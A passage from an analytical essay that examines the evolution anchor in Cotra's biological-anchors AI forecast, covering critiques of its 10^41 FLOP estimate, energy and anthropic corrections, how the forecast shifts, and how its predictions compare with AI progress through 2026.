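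Her other reason is that natural fitness is a noisy signal. A flood kills clever and stupid animals alike, whereas an engineer could test for the desired behaviour directly. But it is hard to know what to test. Animals bred to pass a narrow test may become good at that test and nothing else, and the variety of natural challenges may be part of what made human intelligence general. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests, which would help only if someone could design such a series.

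Shulman and Bostrom decline to estimate the total saving, saying it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's total, those savings would leave 10^36, 10^31 and 10^16 FLOP. A human brain does 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds, so 25 orders of magnitude can't be a realistic saving from her starting point. It is less implausible from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where it would leave about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Subtracting the full saving from a lineage-only total would count part of it twice, because dropping unhelpful lineages is one of the ways to save.

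Cotra cites AlphaStar as evidence that large savings are possible, since its training took less computation than a second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, she argues, AlphaStar should be only as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. Instead, it could play a complicated strategy game very well. This comparison hardly depends on counting small animals. At the 10^20 FLOP/s assumed above for vertebrate ancestors, AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP equal 17 minutes of evolution, which is still negligible on an evolutionary timescale.

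The comparison depends on how one weighs skill at a single game against the abilities of an animal that has to feed itself and escape predators. By Cotra's estimate, AlphaStar also needed 10,000 lifetimes' worth of experience, so it looks efficient compared with evolution but very inefficient compared with a human player. GPT-3, a language model that took about the same amount of computation according to Astral Codex Ten, is a better example because its abilities were much broader. But GPT-3 learned from text written by people, and its total doesn't include the computation it took to evolve their brains.

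Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, finds the evolution anchor implausible for two reasons. One is that head start, since machine-learning systems can use human knowledge to skip large parts of evolution. The other is that stochastic gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary search. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of a network's parameters would affect its errors, in one backward pass through the network. An evolutionary algorithm only measures how well each complete variant performs, so it would need a million tests to get the same information about a million parameters by changing them one at a time.

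Evolutionary methods can do better than that worst case. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* (2023) describes a class of them, based on a population genetics model, that closely approximates gradient descent in theory and on a standard handwritten-digit recognition task. The two kinds of search can therefore behave alike, but they may not need the same amount of compute, since the evolutionary version still has to test variants to find a direction that gradient descent calculates. A stronger reply is that gradient descent loses some of its advantage when feedback is rare. Cotra's long-horizon anchor assumes gradient descent and is still within three orders of magnitude of the evolution anchor.

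Hobbhahn cuts the anchor's weight from Cotra's 10% to 3% in his revised version of her model, and to 5% in his personal forecast. He keeps the estimate of 10^41 operations. This is consistent with his argument, because gradient descent beating natural selection would make the evolution hypothesis less likely but wouldn't change how many operations the animals performed.

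## How corrections to the total change the forecast

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the activity of nervous systems. A rerun of evolution would also need other things, some of which could take more computation than the neurons.

### A world for the animals to live in

Sempere objected that neurons fire in response to stimuli, so anyone who simulates the neurons must also simulate whatever produces the stimuli. A program that trains a Go player, for example, has to keep track of the board as well as run the player's network. Jennifer Lin made a similar point in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. She added that each simulated brain would need a body that could sense and act on its surroundings. Lin thought this could take up a significant fraction of the total compute, but neither she nor Sempere gave a figure.

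The compute needed to simulate a world depends almost entirely on how detailed that world has to be. Sempere's least demanding example was the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for Minecraft, or for one global model of the atmosphere, for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is less than a hundred-billionth of the evolution anchor, but a weather model doesn't include food for animals. A blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom and got 10^60 FLOP, assuming one operation per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think that rate is far too low.

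They spent about 20 hours looking for a defensible figure in between, then gave up. This was hard partly because choosing the smallest world in which intelligence might evolve requires guessing what evolution needed, while the anchor is appealing because it starts from what actually happened.

One commenter on Sempere's post asked how detailed the environment could be before simulating it added much to the total compute. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment hardly changes the total. Spread over Earth's surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, that would give each 10-by-10-metre tile nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, or roughly one graphics card. The commenter thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. Sempere was less sure that anyone could divide a planet this way, since things move between tiles and the whole world has to stay consistent.

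Split among the 10^21 nematodes, the same budget would give each one 4,000 FLOP/s for its surroundings, less than half of what its nervous system uses. Giving every nematode a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP. The 10^10 vertebrate ancestors assumed earlier use 10^10 FLOP/s each, so the same card would raise their total by only about one order of magnitude. Nematodes' nervous systems use so little compute that even a small overhead per animal can exceed it.

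Simulating a worm's surroundings surely takes less than a graphics card, because an animal with 302 neurons can't respond to much of the detail in them. If the surroundings took ten times as much computation as the nervous system, the total would rise by about one order of magnitude. Cotra added no term for the environment. She expected running the model to take more computation than simulating its environment, partly because game-playing systems and the games they play used similar amounts.

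The same problem of overhead arises with DNA, which Cotra thought might take more computation to simulate than the neurons of early animals. The genome of *C. elegans* has about 100 million letters. Copying each letter once per worm, at one operation per letter, would take 10^8 FLOP, only 1% of what the nervous system performs in a twelve-day life. Updating every letter once a second would take 10^8 FLOP/s, 10,000 times the nervous system's rate. So the correction could be trivial if a simulation only has to pass on genes with mutations, but very large if it has to simulate what genes do inside cells.

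### Checks based on energy

The energy available on Earth sets an upper limit on the total without requiring a count of animals. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough to erase 10^47 bits at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space. Erdil then makes four reductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt list.

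| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum | 4 to 5 |
| Most of Earth's energy does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 |

Together, these corrections remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. This is four orders of magnitude above Cotra's total, so the two estimates are compatible.

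Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by replacing the theoretical minimum with human efficiency. They got a ceiling of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's energy consumption, and 2 × 10^40 using all the food a person eats. Their best guesses are much lower, at 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37. Both ceilings are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, which would mean she counted more computation than Earth's energy could support.

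However, the method they describe doesn't give those ceilings. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, Earth's energy budget for a billion years gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The published ceiling is about three million times lower, and they don't explain the difference. Cotra's nematodes would need 2 × 10^11 watts for their nervous systems at the human brain's efficiency, which is less than two millionths of Earth's energy budget. Energy alone therefore doesn't rule out her figure. A ceiling based on human efficiency also holds only if small animals compute no more efficiently than we do, and their shorter wiring might make them more efficient.

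None of these limits accounts for simulating the environment. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself, so a computer with Earth's whole energy budget might still be unable to simulate Earth.

### Whether Earth was lucky

People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether evolution produces intelligence on one planet in a million or on almost every planet. Earth's total covers the computation in one successful run and leaves out any failures. Erdil's first suggestion was to divide the total by the probability of success. Nobody knows that probability, and it could be so small that the anchor would be useless as an upper bound.

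The AI researcher John Schulman replied that running many separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for much longer. In a comment under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil used a model by the economist Robin Hanson to work out how much less useful it is. The model assumes that intelligence requires N hard steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them in a time T is proportional to T^N, as long as T is short. With ten steps, doubling the time makes success about a thousand times more likely.

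Erdil infers from the model that a planet has about a 10^-20 chance of producing an expanding civilisation in ten billion years. Making success likely would require multiplying the time, and therefore the computation, by about 10^(20/N), where N is the number of hard steps. This factor is 100 for ten steps, about 2,000 for six and about 5 million for three. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimates six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and that Erdil concludes the correction is probably within six orders of magnitude.

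The right correction could also be zero. Luck in the origin of life doesn't matter to an engineer who starts with neurons. In Hanson's model, the hard steps tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, so the change from apes to humans happened too quickly to be one of them. Erdil argues that no adjustment is necessary if the abilities behind general intelligence appeared mostly in the last ten million years, though he remains unsure. Someone in the discussion also recalled hearing that octopuses, birds and humans became fairly intelligent independently, which suggests that the earlier stages didn't need extraordinary luck either. The two arguments cover different stretches of evolution, so together they make a correction near six orders of magnitude look unlikely.

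### What moving the anchor does

Cotra combined her anchors by giving each a probability of being about right. Here they are in order of median training cost.

| Hypothesis | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| More computation than any anchor predicts | 10% |

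Cotra thought someone could defend 25% for the last row, but not 50% or more. Her timeline calculation counts that row as no transformative AI this century.

The first three hypotheses have a combined weight of 35% and the fourth brings it to 65%, so the combined distribution's median is far below the evolution anchor and moves little when that anchor is corrected. Suppose the evolution anchor's distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.4 orders of magnitude. About 11% of it is then below 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Moving the centre up by three orders of magnitude reduces that share to 4%, and moving it down by three raises it to 26%. Because the evolution anchor has a weight of only 10%, the overall chance that 3 × 10^34 FLOP would be enough falls by less than one percentage point with the upward shift and rises by about 1.4 points with the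 downward shift.

Scott Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten makes a more drastic change by removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one. The forecast again barely moves, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel.

The date at which developers could afford the evolution anchor itself moves much more. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra's model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute is the amount developers can afford, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the anchor moves from 10^41 to 10^44 FLOP, the delay is

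log(1,000) / log(3.6) = 5.4 years

The delay would be 2.9 years at the 10.7-fold annual growth that the retrospective reports for recent years. Neither rate is likely to last until 10^41 FLOP is affordable, because both depend on companies spending several times as much every few years. If effective compute only doubled every two years, the delay would be 20 years.

| Change to the anchor | Shift, orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6-fold a year | Years at 10.7-fold a year | Years if doubling every two years |
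|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer counts of animals | +0.6 to +1.3 | 1 to 2 later | 0.6 to 1.3 later | 4 to 9 later |
| Worked example | +3 | 5 later | 3 later | 20 later |
| Energy-based limit of 10^45 FLOP | +4 | 7 later | 4 later | 27 later |
| Largest likely correction for luck | +6 | 11 later | 6 later | 40 later |
| A graphics card for every worm | +7 | 13 later | 7 later | 47 later |
| Human lineage only, with 10^17 tiny ancestors | −4.3 | 8 earlier | 4 earlier | 29 earlier |

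How much these delays matter depends on how someone uses the anchor. Someone who treats 10^41 FLOP as a loose upper bound concludes only that the true requirement is probably lower. Raising the bound to 10^47 then spreads the probability over a wider range, with little effect on the forecast for the next decade or two. Someone who treats 10^41 as a likely value, and projects the growth of computing until developers can afford that much, has to accept the whole delay. The commenter who answered Sempere had assumed that everyone used the anchor as an upper bound, and thought that anyone using it as a likely value should stop.

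Sempere considered a third use of the anchor, as an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level intelligence. He believed that literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing such intelligence, which made the anchor a forceful argument even for people who doubted the other anchors. For that argument, underestimating the compute is worse than overestimating it. Counting too many beetles leaves the bound higher than necessary but still valid, whereas leaving out an environment that takes a lot of compute to simulate could make it too low. Even so, he recommended only small changes of belief, from about 0.1% for people who barely rely on the anchor to about 10% for those who take its weight in Cotra's forecast seriously, with larger changes for anyone who relies on it more.

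### The forecast's record since 2020

Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten finds that she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, a task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, without changing the number of nematodes, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

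Cotra's more recent forecasts have also been too cautious. At the start of 2026, the best AI system tested by the research group METR was Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. Cotra predicted that by the end of the year, the best system would have the same success rate on tasks that take about 24 hours. Within weeks she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which explains why her prediction already looked too low. In his 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that AI systems were working through tasks that take humans hours and were about to reach tasks that take a day. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also covers a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI and AI's continuing difficulty in running a business.

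These systems used a tiny fraction of the evolution anchor's computation. Epoch AI's mid-2026 figure for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 14 orders of magnitude below the anchor's 10^41 and equals 50 seconds of computation by Cotra's nematodes. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would take another 20 years to close the gap. Recent progress has also depended less on size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies improved existing models by training them to reason, which for a time gave similar gains with a tiny fraction of the computation.

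One commenter on Erdil's post argued that a theory based on evolution's total computation should be dismissed because it fails to explain the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that the anchor was only an upper bound. He also thought that a decade in which training compute grew by six or seven orders of magnitude was weak evidence against a requirement near 10^40 FLOP. That second claim is harder to defend now that training runs far smaller than 10^40 FLOP have produced systems that can often complete several hours of skilled software work.

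A transformative system trained with about 10^27 FLOP would be even stronger evidence. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, such a run in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. Under the evolution hypothesis, using the same bell curve as before, the chance that so little compute would be enough is about 2%.
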